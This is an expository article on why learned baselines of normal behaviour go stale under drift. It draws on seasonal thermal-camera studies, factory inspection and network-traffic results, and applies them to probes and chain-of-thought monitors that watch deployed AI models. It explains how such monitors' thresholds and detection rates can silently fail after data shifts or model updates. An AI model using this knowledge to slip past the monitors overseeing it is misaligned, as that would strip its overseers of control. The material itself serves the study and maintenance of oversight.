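# Learned baselines of normal behaviour that go stale: from seasonal change in camera anomaly detectors to monitors of deployed AI models

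## How a detector learns what is normal

Anomaly detection is the branch of statistics and machine learning that looks for cases markedly different from the usual ones. Banks use it to find suspicious payments, and network administrators use it to notice break-ins. Examples of anomalies are scarce, and a new one may look unlike any seen before. The common approach, as Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues explain in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020), is therefore to model the normal cases and treat departures from that model as anomalies.

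The method becomes less reliable when what is normal changes. Detectors fitted to outdoor camera footage make more errors as temperature, light and season diverge from conditions during the fitting period. Companies that run large AI models now use detectors on those models too, to catch misuse by users or bad behaviour by the model. Whether these detectors go out of date in the same way, and how often they would need refitting, depends a good deal on how they work.

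### From normal data to a score

An engineer begins with a reference set, a collection of cases from a period the engineer assumes was normal. Nobody checks every case, so the set can contain undetected anomalies, and Ruff and colleagues warn that the more it contains, the more they distort the boundary of the normal. A program uses the reference set to estimate a learned baseline, a model of normal behaviour that may be as simple as an average and a spread or as complex as a neural network. The baseline is used to give each new case an anomaly score, which measures how far the case is from normal. Finally, the engineer picks a threshold, and the detector raises an alarm for every case that scores at or above it.

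One simple scoring rule, the Mahalanobis distance, needs only the mean and the covariance of the normal data. The mean μ is their centre. The covariance matrix Σ records how widely each measurement varies and how strongly the measurements rise and fall together. The score of a new case x is

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

or, in words, the distance from the centre in units of the data's own spread in that direction. Using it amounts to fitting a bell curve in several dimensions and asking how improbable the new case would be under that curve.

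Take an AI coding assistant, and suppose a monitor records two numbers for each session: how many files the assistant opened and how many commands it ran. Four normal sessions gave (13, 13), (7, 7), (11, 9) and (9, 11). Their mean is (10, 10). Each number has a variance of 5, the average of the squared deviations 9, 9, 1 and 1. The covariance between the two numbers is 4, because sessions with many files also tend to have many commands. If a and b stand for a new session's deviations from 10, the formula becomes

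D² = (5a² − 8ab + 5b²) / 9

A session with 12 files and 12 commands has D² = 8/9, or a distance of about 0.94, while a session with 12 files and 8 commands has D² = 8, or a distance of about 2.83. The two sessions are equally far from the centre in straight-line distance, and each individual count falls within the range of the reference sessions. The 12-and-8 session stands out only because it breaks the usual pattern of files and commands rising together. All four reference sessions score 1.41, so a threshold of 2 would flag the 12-and-8 session and pass the 12-and-12 one.

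Images have far too many pixels, with far too tangled relations between them, for a single bell curve to describe well. A common choice there is an autoencoder, a neural network in two halves. The encoder f squeezes an input into a much shorter list of numbers, and the decoder g rebuilds the input from that list. Training on normal data adjusts both halves until the rebuilt versions come as close as possible to the originals. The score is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between an input and its rebuilt version:

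s(x) = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

The network has to compress its input into a short code because without that limit it could copy the input, and would then reproduce anomalies as accurately as normal data. To compress the input, it has to exploit regularities in the normal data, so it makes larger errors on inputs that break them. Video detectors often work this way. *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (Alinezhad Noghre, Danesh Pazho and Tabkhi, 2025) describes networks that train only on normal footage and either rebuild the frames or predict the next ones, with a large error taken as a sign of something abnormal.

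In the coding example, the best linear autoencoder with a one-number code keeps only a session's position along the line where files equal commands. It rebuilds the 12-and-12 session perfectly, for an error of 0, and turns the 12-and-8 session into (10, 10), for an error of 8. This agrees with the Mahalanobis distance. But the autoencoder would also perfectly rebuild a session with 40 files and 40 commands, which is unlike anything in the reference set and has a Mahalanobis distance above 14. Whether a change in the world disturbs a detector therefore depends on the scoring rule as well as on the size of the change.

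### The threshold and its errors

An engineer can set a threshold without examples of harm. The engineer decides what share of harmless cases may trigger false alarms, scores a fresh batch of harmless cases, and sets the threshold so that this share of them scores at or above it. With 1,000 harmless sessions and a tolerance of 1 per cent, the threshold is the tenth-highest score.

The lower the tolerated rate of false alarms, the more harmless cases are needed to set the threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates the minimum. If the threshold is set just above the highest of m harmless scores, the chance that more than a share α of future harmless cases will reach it is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. To be 95 per cent confident of staying within 5 per cent false alarms, an operator needs 59 harmless cases. At the same confidence, a tolerance of 0.1 per cent requires 2,995.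 The formula requires the harmless cases to be independent of one another and to come from the same distribution as the cases the detector will meet in use, which is no longer true once drift occurs.

We can define the usual measures of error using the invented counts below. A detector has scored 100 harmless cases and 10 bad ones on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Anomaly score | Harmless cases | Bad cases |
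|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of bad cases that it misses. With the threshold at 4, the false-positive rate is 2 per cent and the false-negative rate is 60 per cent, because 6 of the 10 bad cases score below 4. Lowering the threshold to 3 raises the false-positive rate to 10 per cent and cuts the false-negative rate to 30 per cent. A threshold's operating point is its false-positive rate paired with its detection rate, the share of bad cases that the detector flags. These rates are 2 and 40 per cent at a threshold of 4, and 10 and 70 per cent at a threshold of 3.

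Researchers often want a single figure that does not depend on where somebody put the threshold. The standard one is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a random bad case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of a bad case and S⁻ is the score of a harmless one. The table contains 100 × 10 = 1,000 pairs. The bad case scores higher in 802 of them and the same in 142. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (802 + 71) / 1,000 = 0.873. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

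If conditions change so that every score, harmless or bad, rises by one point, the ranking stays the same and the AUROC is still 0.873. But the threshold is still 4, and cases that used to score 3 now reach it, so the false-positive rate rises from 2 to 10 per cent. Gao makes the general point that operators deploy a threshold, not an AUROC. A study that reports only AUROC before and after a change doesn't show whether the old threshold still works.

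False alarms also become more likely when a detector checks a task at many steps. If each step of a harmless task has a 5 per cent chance of setting off the alarm, and the steps are independent, a ten-step task will set it off at least once about 40 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A small rise in the rate per step can therefore mean many more alarms for people to review.

### What a monitor of an AI model can read

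The monitored AI models are mostly large language models, which take in text and produce text. A monitor can read what the user types and what the model answers. Many models also work as agents, which use software tools to run commands, open files and send requests to websites. A monitor can then also read these actions and what the tools return. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* describes a second language model that reads this reasoning for signs of cheating.

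Besides text, a monitor with access to the inside of the model can read its activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of monitor. A text monitor is typically a second language model, which can be precise but adds cost and delay each time it runs. An activation monitor reuses numbers that the first model has already computed, so it can be small enough to score every word fragment as the model processes it.

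Another reason to read a model's activations is to find anomalies in how it handles an input, whatever the input looks like. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, is interested in such anomalies. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (short for "eliciting latent knowledge") notes that a model may process an outlandish input in an ordinary way and an innocuous one in an abnormal way. The drawback of reading activations is that they depend on the model as well as on the input, so a model update, such as further training or a new version, can change them even if users type exactly the same things.

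### One-class baselines and labelled probes

The one-class baselines described so far, which engineers fit only to normal data, can be applied to language models with little change. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) computes the mean and covariance of a model's activations in each layer on a set of trusted examples. It then scores new examples by Mahalanobis distance, one of many scoring rules the paper tests. Calculating this distance requires inverting the covariance matrix, which is impossible unless there are more trusted examples than activations in the layer, and those can number in the thousands. One remedy, which the paper also tests, is to measure distance only along the few directions in which activations vary most.

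Most of the activation monitors that companies have built for their own models are instead probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations from examples labelled harmful or harmless. In the simplest version, the probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and training picks the weights that best separate the two groups. The probe measures whether new activations resemble the harmful training examples more than the harmless ones, not how unusual they are in general.

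It might seem that a probe has no baseline to go out of date. But its score, too, needs a threshold, and the threshold comes largely from harmless data:

- Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, an account of misuse probes for Google's language model, choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of errors on validation data. Flagging ordinary harmless prompts weighs ten times as much in that sum as missing attacks, because real attacks are very rare in the traffic.
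- The linear probe on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) has a threshold that makes it refuse 0.1 per cent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats.
- Alfano and colleagues let their monitor flag at most 5 per cent of a set of benign agent sessions.

In each case the labelled attacks shape the score, while harmless traffic from a particular time and place mostly or entirely determines the alarm threshold.

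Suppose a probe for the coding sessions is trained on labelled examples of data theft, in which an agent opens many files and runs few commands. Its score is files minus commands, with a threshold of 4, so it flags the 12-and-8 session and passes the 12-and-12 one, as the Mahalanobis detector does. If users now bring longer jobs, so that a typical session has 20 files and 20 commands, the probe's score is still 0, but the Mahalanobis distance jumps to 4.7 and that detector flags nearly every session. If instead a new tool bundles several commands into one, so that a typical harmless session has 10 files and 6 commands, the probe's score rises to 4, and both the probe and the Mahalanobis detector flag the session. A labelled probe is therefore unaffected by a change in normal behaviour only when the change leaves its weighted sum the same.

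### Kinds of drift

Drift is change over time in the data that reach a detector. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, distinguish two kinds. In the first, only the inputs change, as when a weather model trained on autumn data begins to receive winter data but the relationship between the readings and the weather stays the same. In the second, the relationship itself changes, as when a new strain of an illness makes the same symptoms point to a different disease. For a monitor of an AI model, the first kind would be harmless requests on new subjects, and the second would be a familiar type of request that has become a way to do harm.

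Drift also varies in timing. It is gradual when a new pattern replaces the old one little by little, as when a machine's vibrations change over years of wear. Khan and Sadaoui distinguish a period in which old and new cases mix from a slow passage through intermediate stages, but "gradual" can describe both.

In recurring drift, an earlier pattern returns after an interval. Household spending rises every holiday season and falls afterwards, and *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives the change of seasons as its example. A baseline that fits badly in December may fit well again in March without anyone updating it, and data from last December may be more useful this December than data from October.

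Sudden drift happens at a single moment. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, shopping habits changed within days, and a bank whose fraud detector had learned from the previous month's payments got no early warning from weeks of gradually worsening results.

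## What outdoor cameras show about changing seasons

Most recordings used to test video anomaly detectors are too short to include a change of season. Avenue, a standard dataset, runs for half an hour, and ShanghaiTech Campus for 3.6 hours. *Seasons in Drift* (Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with the Long-term Thermal Drift (LTD) dataset, recorded over eight months by a single thermal camera on the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark. It contains a two-minute clip from every half-hour, 298 hours in all, and weather records at ten-minute intervals.

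### One camera, six models

A thermal camera turns infrared radiation into shades of grey. The Aalborg camera is uncalibrated, so a given shade does not stand for a fixed temperature. As the air, water and paving warm up, the whole picture changes, and people who look lighter than their background in one season can look darker than it in another.

Nikolov and colleagues trained six models on this footage. Four learn from unlabelled frames and produce an error for each new frame. The simplest is a plain autoencoder. VQVAE2 is an autoencoder that encodes frames using a learned set of patterns, which should make it more robust. The other two are versions of MNAD, an anomaly detector that adds a memory of typical events to an autoencoder. One version reconstructs the current frame, and the other predicts a frame from the previous four. The remaining two models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, are object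 detectors, which learn from labelled images to draw boxes around people.

The researchers trained each model three times, once on 13 February, the coldest day, once on the week of 13 to 20 February, and once on the whole month. For the four models trained without labels, every training set had 5,000 frames, so the month's set was more varied but no larger. The test frames came from January (−0.5 °C on average, as cold as February), April (4.5 °C) and August (16.9 °C). The table gives the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the real frame and the model's version of it, averaged over each test set.

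| Model | Training period | January | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | Day | 0.0096 | 0.0202 | 0.0242 |
| | Week | 0.0061 | 0.0167 | 0.0212 |
| | Month | 0.0042 | 0.0109 | 0.0147 |
| VQVAE2 | Day | 0.0051 | 0.0072 | 0.0068 |
| | Week | 0.0039 | 0.0066 | 0.0061 |
| | Month | 0.0021 | 0.0039 | 0.0035 |
| MNAD, rebuilding | Day | 0.0028 | 0.0057 | 0.0069 |
| | Week | 0.0065 | 0.0066 | 0.0062 |
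| | Month | 0.0015 | 0.0041 | 0.0048 |
| MNAD, predicting | Day | 0.0008 | 0.0007 | 0.0009 |
| | Week | 0.0007 | 0.0006 | 0.0007 |
| | Month | 0.0007 | 0.0006 | 0.0007 |

After training on a month of data, the autoencoder's error is 3.5 times as high in August as in January, and the error of MNAD's reconstruction version is 3.2 times as high. VQVAE2's error rises less and is slightly higher in April than in August, although August was 12 degrees warmer. April was the most humid month, so temperature alone may not be the right measure of how much conditions had changed.

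Two rows don't fit the pattern of rising error. The predicting MNAD's error stays flat whatever it trained on. The week-trained rebuilding MNAD's error is also flat, but about as high as the day-trained version's in August. In January it is more than twice the day-trained version's, which is odd, and Nikolov and colleagues do not explain it. The table has one figure for each combination, so we can't tell whether a second training run would have given the same result.

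Training the plain autoencoder on all of February instead of a single day lowered its error in every test month but did not remove the seasonal rise. From January to August, the error grew by 0.0146 (2.5-fold) for the day-trained version and by 0.0105 (3.5-fold) for the month-trained version. The wider sample of February mainly improved the model on scenes that resembled February.

The object detectors also did worse outside winter. Their score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds the right objects in the right places. The month-trained YOLOv5 fell from 0.793 in January to 0.486 in April and 0.483 in August, and the month-trained Faster R-CNN fell from 0.640 to 0.256 and 0.318 over the same months. Nikolov and colleagues conclude that more varied training data made all the models better and more stable, but the day-trained version of each object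 detector scored higher than the month-trained one in all three test months. Each detector was trained on only 100 frames, because people had to label the frames by hand.

### Temperature, humidity and the week in March

Nikolov and colleagues measured how strongly the errors of the models trained on a month of data correlated with the weather, the time of day and the amount of movement in the scene. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

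| Model | Temperature | Humidity | Day or night | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| VQVAE2 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| MNAD, rebuilding | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| MNAD, predicting | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.68 |

Wind and rain correlated only weakly with it, at below 0.2. All the published correlations are positive, even those between temperature and the object detectors' accuracy, even though accuracy fell in the warmer months. The figures probably give the strength of each relation without its direction.

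The researchers also ran Granger tests, which check whether earlier values of one series help to predict another. For the three models whose errors rose, temperature and the day-night cycle passed all three versions of the test, humidity passed two, and activity passed none. A factor can pass the test without being the cause. Temperature, humidity and daylight all change with the seasons, and eight months of data from one camera aren't enough to separate their effects cleanly.

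To find when drift set in, Nikolov and colleagues trained two standard outlier detectors on February's temperature, humidity, day-night cycle and autoencoder errors, then looked for the first seven days in a row on which both found many outliers. This gave 5 March, less than a week after the training month ended. That date may not show how long a February baseline stays valid, because the weather was itself among the inputs. March was on average 4 degrees warmer than February, so the outlier detectors could have reacted to the mild weather even if the autoencoder's errors had hardly changed.

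The researchers then retrained five of the models, all but the plain autoencoder, on the February frames plus an equal number from the week after 5 March. They report that this improved later performance by an average of 25 per cent. Among the models trained without labels, the reconstruction version of MNAD improved most. Its error fell from 0.0041 to 0.0015 in April and from 0.0048 to 0.0025 in August. VQVAE2's error fell from 0.0039 to 0.0033 in April and from 0.0035 to 0.0030 in August.

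These gains cannot all be credited to the March data being more recent, because retraining also doubled the number of frames. A fair comparison would have added 5,000 more frames from February instead. January provides a rough check because its weather was like February's, so the models had little seasonal change to adapt to. The error of the MNAD version that reconstructs frames fell by 60 per cent in January, about as much as in April (63 per cent) and more than in August (48 per cent), so much of that model's improvement probably came from having more images. By contrast, YOLOv5's score rose by 10 per cent in January, 37 per cent in April and 27 per cent in August, which is consistent with the March frames supplying something that February's lacked.

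### Errors on ordinary frames

Nikolov and colleagues measured the errors of the four unlabelled models only on ordinary footage. They had no labelled anomalies to test the models on and set no alarm threshold, so the results show that anomaly scores rose but not how many false alarms or missed events would follow. They also picked frames to spread as widely as possible over time and temperature, which gives unusual weather more weight in the averages than it would have in continuous footage.

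This matters most for the predicting MNAD, which appears to perform best. Nikolov and colleagues attribute its steadiness to skip connections, which carry fine detail from the encoder to the decoder without passing through the compressed code. The rebuilding version has no such links. Skip connections let a network reproduce an unfamiliar background, but they might let it reproduce an unfamiliar event equally well. The correlation of 0.68 with activity is some evidence against this, since it shows that the error responds to movement. But ordinary movement is not an anomaly, so only a test with labelled events could show whether the network misses them.

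Leroux, Li and Simoens tested MNAD in simulated weather in *Multi-branch Neural Networks for Video Anomaly Detection in Adverse Lighting and Weather* (2022). They darkened the Avenue footage and drew rain on it. The test frames contain 47 abnormal events, such as people running, loitering or throwing things. MNAD's AUROC was 83.9 per cent at full brightness without rain. It fell to 72.3 when brightness was cut to a fifth, and to 52.8, close to guessing, when torrential rain was added as well. In torrential rain at full brightness, MemAE, another autoencoder with a memory, scored 78.9, against 64.9 for MNAD.

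Leroux and colleagues also tested their own detector, which estimates the background of each frame and subtracts it, on real footage from a square in Antwerp. They trained it on part of one day's video and ran it on other days between November and January. Most of the false alarms were night-time frames with light reflecting off wet ground, and updating only the part of the network that models the background removed most of these. The fallen leaves present during training had also been cleared away, and the researchers expected this harmless change to cause false alarms too. They give examples rather than error rates for this footage, so the test doesn't measure how large the problem is.

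### Which came first, February or August?

Nikolov and colleagues report filming the Aalborg footage in two periods, May to September 2020 and January to May 2021. The only February in those periods is in 2021. If the training frames come from that month, the camera filmed the August test frames about six months before them, so the August test does not show the models ageing after training.

Two later descriptions of the data give a different year for the training day. *ChaLearn LAP Seasons in Drift Challenge* (Johansen, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2023) and ChaLearn's dataset page, *Long-Term Thermal Imaging (LTD, ECCV'22)*, both give the date as 13 February 2020. But they also say the recordings run from 14 May 2020 to 30 April 2021, which rules that date out. The year is probably a slip, although the Aalborg group did have some images from February 2020, which it used to validate the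 object detectors.

The date of the training footage makes little difference to the conclusion. If the models were trained on footage from February 2020, the August frames were recorded six months after the training data and the January frames eleven months after. Yet all the month-trained models that drifted have their lowest error in January. On either dating, the errors depend on how much conditions differ from those of the training month, not on how much time has passed.

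### The same harbour, month by month

Johansen and colleagues organised a competition on an extended version of the Aalborg data, covering 188 days with labelled people, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles. It concerned object detection, so it tells us about labelled models rather than baselines of normal footage, but it filled in the months that the first study had skipped. Competitors trained on a day, a week or a month of February, and the organisers scored them on eight other months. Their version of mean average precision is stricter than the one in the first study, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. These are the results for training on the full month:

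| Entry | Jan | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' YOLOv5 | 0.307 | 0.285 | 0.204 | 0.156 | 0.154 | 0.144 | 0.194 | 0.183 |
| Winning team | 0.414 | 0.373 | 0.341 | 0.303 | 0.293 | 0.257 | 0.311 | 0.478 |

Accuracy declines into the summer, is lowest in July and then partly recovers, as expected if the drift is recurring. It follows temperature only loosely. In the original dataset's weather records, July was about 4 degrees cooler than August, yet both entries did worse in July. September is harder to interpret because the winning team had its best month while the organisers' model did not recover further.

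More varied training data helped, up to a point. The winning team's overall score, which weights more distant months more heavily, rose from 0.280 after training on a day of data to 0.324 after a week and 0.338 after a month. The runners-up used only the week's data even when the month's was available, because the extra images did not improve their result. Johansen and colleagues concluded that the variety of the training data matters much more than the amount.

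Parola, Aakerberg and colleagues (2025), in *LTDv2*, released more than a million frames of the harbour footage from nine months, with almost seven million labels. Fourteen teams reached the final phase of a new competition on this data, and Johansen, Parola and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection Challenge*, still found failures that depended on the month. Aakerberg, Nasrollahi and Moeslund (2026), in *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection via Appearance-Guided Mixture of Experts*, describe a promising detector that chooses among specialised sub-networks according to how the image looks. It ranked more consistently from month to month than the single large networks they compared it with.

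### Texas and Bristol

In *An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection*, Moallem, Pathirage and colleagues (2020) studied images from wildlife cameras in Texas over a longer interval. They trained classifiers on labelled images from July 2017 to tell whether a picture of a watering place contained an animal, then tested them on images from 2019. The cameras recorded only in May, June and July, so both sets come from the same part of the year, which largely takes the season out of the comparison.

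By day, the share of empty pictures that the classifier wrongly marked as containing an animal rose from 2.5 to 22.3 per cent. The share of animals it found fell much less, by 5.4 points to 81.4 per cent. At night, the false-positive rate hardly changed, from 4.1 to 4.2 per cent. The cameras use an infrared flash after dark, which washes out most of the background, whereas daytime pictures show new plants and any rocks or fountains that have moved. The classifier did worse because the background had changed, which can happen between two summers even when the weather is similar.

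Moallem and colleagues built an automatic trigger for retraining. It averages a day's pictures from one site, compares the result with the averages of the training days, and triggers retraining if none is similar enough. On one day in July 2019 that set off the trigger, the old classifier found 67 per cent of the animals and correctly identified 60 per cent of the empty pictures. After retraining with a sample from that day, both figures rose to 100 per cent. They tested on the same pictures before and after retraining, and some of these may have been in the retraining sample, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the classifier would do the next day.

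The longest of these recordings comes from Bristol, where 22 cameras on lampposts photographed the lamp and the sky about once an hour from 2021 to 2025. In *A Multi-Year Urban Streetlight Imagery Dataset for Visual Monitoring*, Li, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) collected 526,096 of these images and trained two autoencoders per camera, one for daytime images and one for night-time images. For each quarter, they measured the reconstruction error and the distance between that quarter's average compressed code and the first quarter's.

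At the 11 cameras with a clear view of the lamp, the reconstruction error fell over the years. Li and colleagues suggest that the lighting had stabilised or that the scenes had become less varied. Blur may also explain the fall, because their sample pictures grow blurrier from year to year and a blurred image has less fine detail to reconstruct. At the 11 cameras with an obstructed view, the error fluctuated without a clear trend while the codes moved steadily away from those of the first quarter, especially at night. A falling reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee that the scene has stayed the same.

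The Bristol results are weak evidence on whether old baselines fail. Li and colleagues describe no cut-off date for the training images, so the autoencoders may have been trained on images from every year they were tested on. The dataset also lacks thorough labels of lamp faults to check detections against.

### Anomaly detectors under changed lighting

Factory inspection data has labelled anomalies and shows the same kinds of object under different light, which the outdoor recordings mostly don't. The detectors usually learn from pictures of flawless products, just as a learned baseline is built from examples of normal behaviour.

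In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) tested four such detectors on pictures of products with missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. They left each test picture as it was, dimmed it by 20 to 60 per cent, or shrank it slightly as if the camera had moved back, and then computed one AUROC over the whole mixture. The detectors' scores fell by between 9.7 and 34.1 points. Two of the best detectors had the largest drops, with CSAD falling from 97.7 to 68.1 per cent and SALAD from 96.4 to 62.3.

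A rise in all scores normally leaves AUROC unchanged, but it can lower AUROC when conditions are mixed, because a good product in dimmed light may then score above a faulty one in normal light. Efe and Temizel separated this effect from worse ranking by also computing AUROC within each condition. SALAD still averaged 85.6 per cent on this measure, so most of its loss came from scores shifting between conditions. CSAD averaged only 75.0 per cent, so most of its loss came from separating good products from faulty ones less well within each condition, which changing the threshold would not fix.

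For comparison, Efe and Temizel trained a classifier on normal pictures and artificial faults. Its score fell from 93.2 to 92.5 per cent on dimmed and shrunken pictures, although it had seen neither kind in training. The changes were simulated, however, and real low light also adds sensor noise and uneven illumination.

Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026), in *Renormaly*, used real changes of lighting, background and viewpoint. Their test detectors store the features of normal images, as computed by a ready-made vision network, and score a new image by its distance from the nearest stored ones. With four different vision networks, the average loss was between 19.9 and 45.2 AUROC points, counting only the conditions that cost a detector at least 5 points. The researchers then left the network alone and rebuilt the stored reference set from 16 normal images taken under the new conditions. They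 measured the share of the loss that this recovered:

φ = (A_rebuilt − A_shifted) / (A_original − A_shifted)

where each A is an AUROC. If a detector dropped from 95 to 55 and rebuilding brought it back to 93, φ would be 38/40, or 0.95. The median φ was between 0.93 and 0.99, depending on the network, and it fell below one half in only one of 40 cases. Cao and colleagues also gave the original reference set 16 extra images, so the gain cannot come from additional data alone. This is the control that the Aalborg retraining lacked.

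They also explain when such a repair can work. If a change affects all images in the same way, the normal cases and the anomalies shift together, and a new reference set can account for the shift. Information is lost when the change varies from image to image along the direction that separates normal from faulty. Outdoor scenes probably undergo both kinds of change, since summer warms the whole harbour while fog and reflections come and go.

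Not every detector gets worse when the light changes. Results vary on MVTec AD 2, a collection that shows each product under at least four kinds of lighting. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that one detector, MSFlow, lost 51.1 per cent of its score for locating defects when the test images had mixed lighting. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) reports that two versions of a newer detector scored 0.7 and 1.1 AUROC points higher on overexposed images than under regular light, but 5.1 and 1.7 points lower under another lighting change. These figures are based on 4 to 12 normal images for each product and condition. They also come from comparing images only with others taken in the same light, so they would not show a general rise in scores of the kind that made SALAD fail.

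The outdoor studies show that a baseline fitted to one season can give about three times the error on ordinary scenes from another, depending on the model and on how much conditions differ from those in the reference set. The lighting tests make it likely that detection also gets worse. But none of the outdoor studies ran a one-class detector with a fixed threshold through the seasons on footage with labelled anomalies, so they did not measure how fast its false alarms would increase.

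## What it means for a baseline to go stale

The reconstruction errors at Aalborg roughly tripled between winter and summer, but a higher score on an ordinary scene is not in itself a mistake. When people say a detector has degraded, they may mean that its threshold no longer gives the intended false alarm rate, that its score no longer ranks bad cases above harmless ones, or that the definition of normal has changed. These problems need different fixes, and a test for one can miss the others.

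A detector is stale when a change in conditions after fitting has moved its error rates outside the range its operator has chosen to accept. A rise in the false positive rate from 1 to 3 per cent makes a detector stale for an operator who tolerates 2 per cent, but not for one who tolerates 5.

### A threshold in the wrong place

Suppose the scores of harmless cases follow a normal distribution and the operator wants 1 per cent of them to raise an alarm. The threshold then belongs 2.326 standard deviations above the mean. If the mean later rises by d standard deviations and the threshold stays where it was, the false-positive rate becomes

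1 − Φ(2.326 − d)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. To see what happens to detection, suppose also that bad cases have the same spread as harmless ones and a mean 3 standard deviations higher, and that the change moves both groups equally.

| Change in all scores (d) | False-positive rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |
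| −0.5 | 0.2% | 57% | 0.983 |
| 0 | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| 0.27 | 2% | 83% | 0.983 |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 |
| 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |

A rise of about a quarter of a standard deviation doubles the false alarms. With 10,000 harmless sessions a day, a rise of one standard deviation increases false alarms from 100 to about 920. The proportional increase is larger at stricter thresholds. A rise of one standard deviation multiplies a 5 per cent false-positive rate by five and a 0.1 per cent rate by eighteen.

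The spread of the scores matters as well as their mean. If the spread grows by a factor r, the false-positive rate becomes 1 − Φ((2.326 − d)/r), so a spread 20 per cent wider gives 2.6 per cent false positives even if the mean does not change. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested how much these two quantities explain, using labelled probes on language models before and after an update. Rescaling the old harmless scores to the new mean and spread reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases. Adjusting the mean alone did so in 46.

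Shire and Kim rescaled real scores instead of assuming a bell curve. This matters because Mahalanobis distances and reconstruction errors often have a longer upper tail than a bell curve, and the threshold sits in that tail. The formula is a good guide to how sensitive a threshold is, but it predicts exact alarm rates poorly.

A fall in scores is easier to overlook than a rise, because the detector raises fewer alarms. Suppose 10 bad sessions arrive each day among the 10,000 harmless ones. The original detector raises about 108 alarms, of which 7 or 8 are genuine. After scores fall by one standard deviation, it raises about 8, of which nearly 4 are genuine. Reviewers have far less to read, and the share of alarms that are genuine rises from 7 to 46 per cent, but the detector now misses more than six bad sessions in ten. In a similar case, one of the updates that Shire and Kim studied, a probe's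 detection rate fell from 73.8 to 36.5 per cent while its AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

### Why AUROC does not reveal the problem

The last column of the table is constant because adding the same amount to every score does not change the order of the cases, as in the earlier example with invented scores. A team that checks only AUROC would pass the detector in every row, including the one with nine times the intended false alarms.

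The proof in *proxymate* (2026) covers any transformation that preserves the order of the scores. So if a detector's AUROC has fallen, neither a new threshold nor an order-preserving rescaling of its scores will restore it.

Thresholds also fail in this way outside AI monitoring. *REDE* (2026) tests models that diagnose cancer from gene activity. In new groups of patients, some of the breast, pancreatic and lung cancer models still ranked tumour samples above the others, but the scores of both kinds of sample had moved across the fixed threshold. Changes in wording can have a similar effect on probes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tests labelled probes that tell correct medical statements from incorrect ones. On one small model, the probe for textbook language had an AUROC of 0.733 on textbook wording and 0.753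 on patients' wording. Even where the AUROC carried over, a threshold tuned on one style of language did not suit another.

A detector with a high AUROC can still have a low detection rate at a strict threshold, even before anything drifts. If the AUROC is A and the false-positive rate is f, the detection rate must be at least 1 − (1 − A)/f. For an AUROC of 0.983, this minimum is 66 per cent at a 5 per cent false-positive rate and zero at 1 per cent.

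The same bound can show that two figures could not have come from the same test. *RankShift* (Ahmed, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.983 for a detector of unusual activity in a supercomputer's logs, but a detection rate of only 21 per cent with 4.6 per cent false alarms. Ahmed attributes the gap to the two figures measuring different properties. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a detector with that AUROC on the same data would detect at least 63 per cent at the same false-alarm rate. The AUROC came from a baseline fitted to the first half of the logs, and the detection rate from one fitted to part of the second half. An operator therefore needs to measure detection and false-alarm rates on the baseline in use.

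### A score that ranks cases wrongly

Ranking can fail severely on network traffic. *AnoShift* (Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022) used records from decoy computers at Kyoto University, which attackers contacted between 2006 and 2015. The study fitted 11 detectors, without using the labels, to traffic from 2006 to 2010. On other traffic from those years, the autoencoder had an AUROC of 81 per cent. It fell to 44 per cent for 2011 to 2013 and to 20 per cent for 2014 and 2015. Isolation Forest, which scores a case by how quickly random splits of the data separate it from the rest, fell from 86 to 75 to 27 per cent over the same periods. In the last period, the best of the 11 detectors reached 50.4 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

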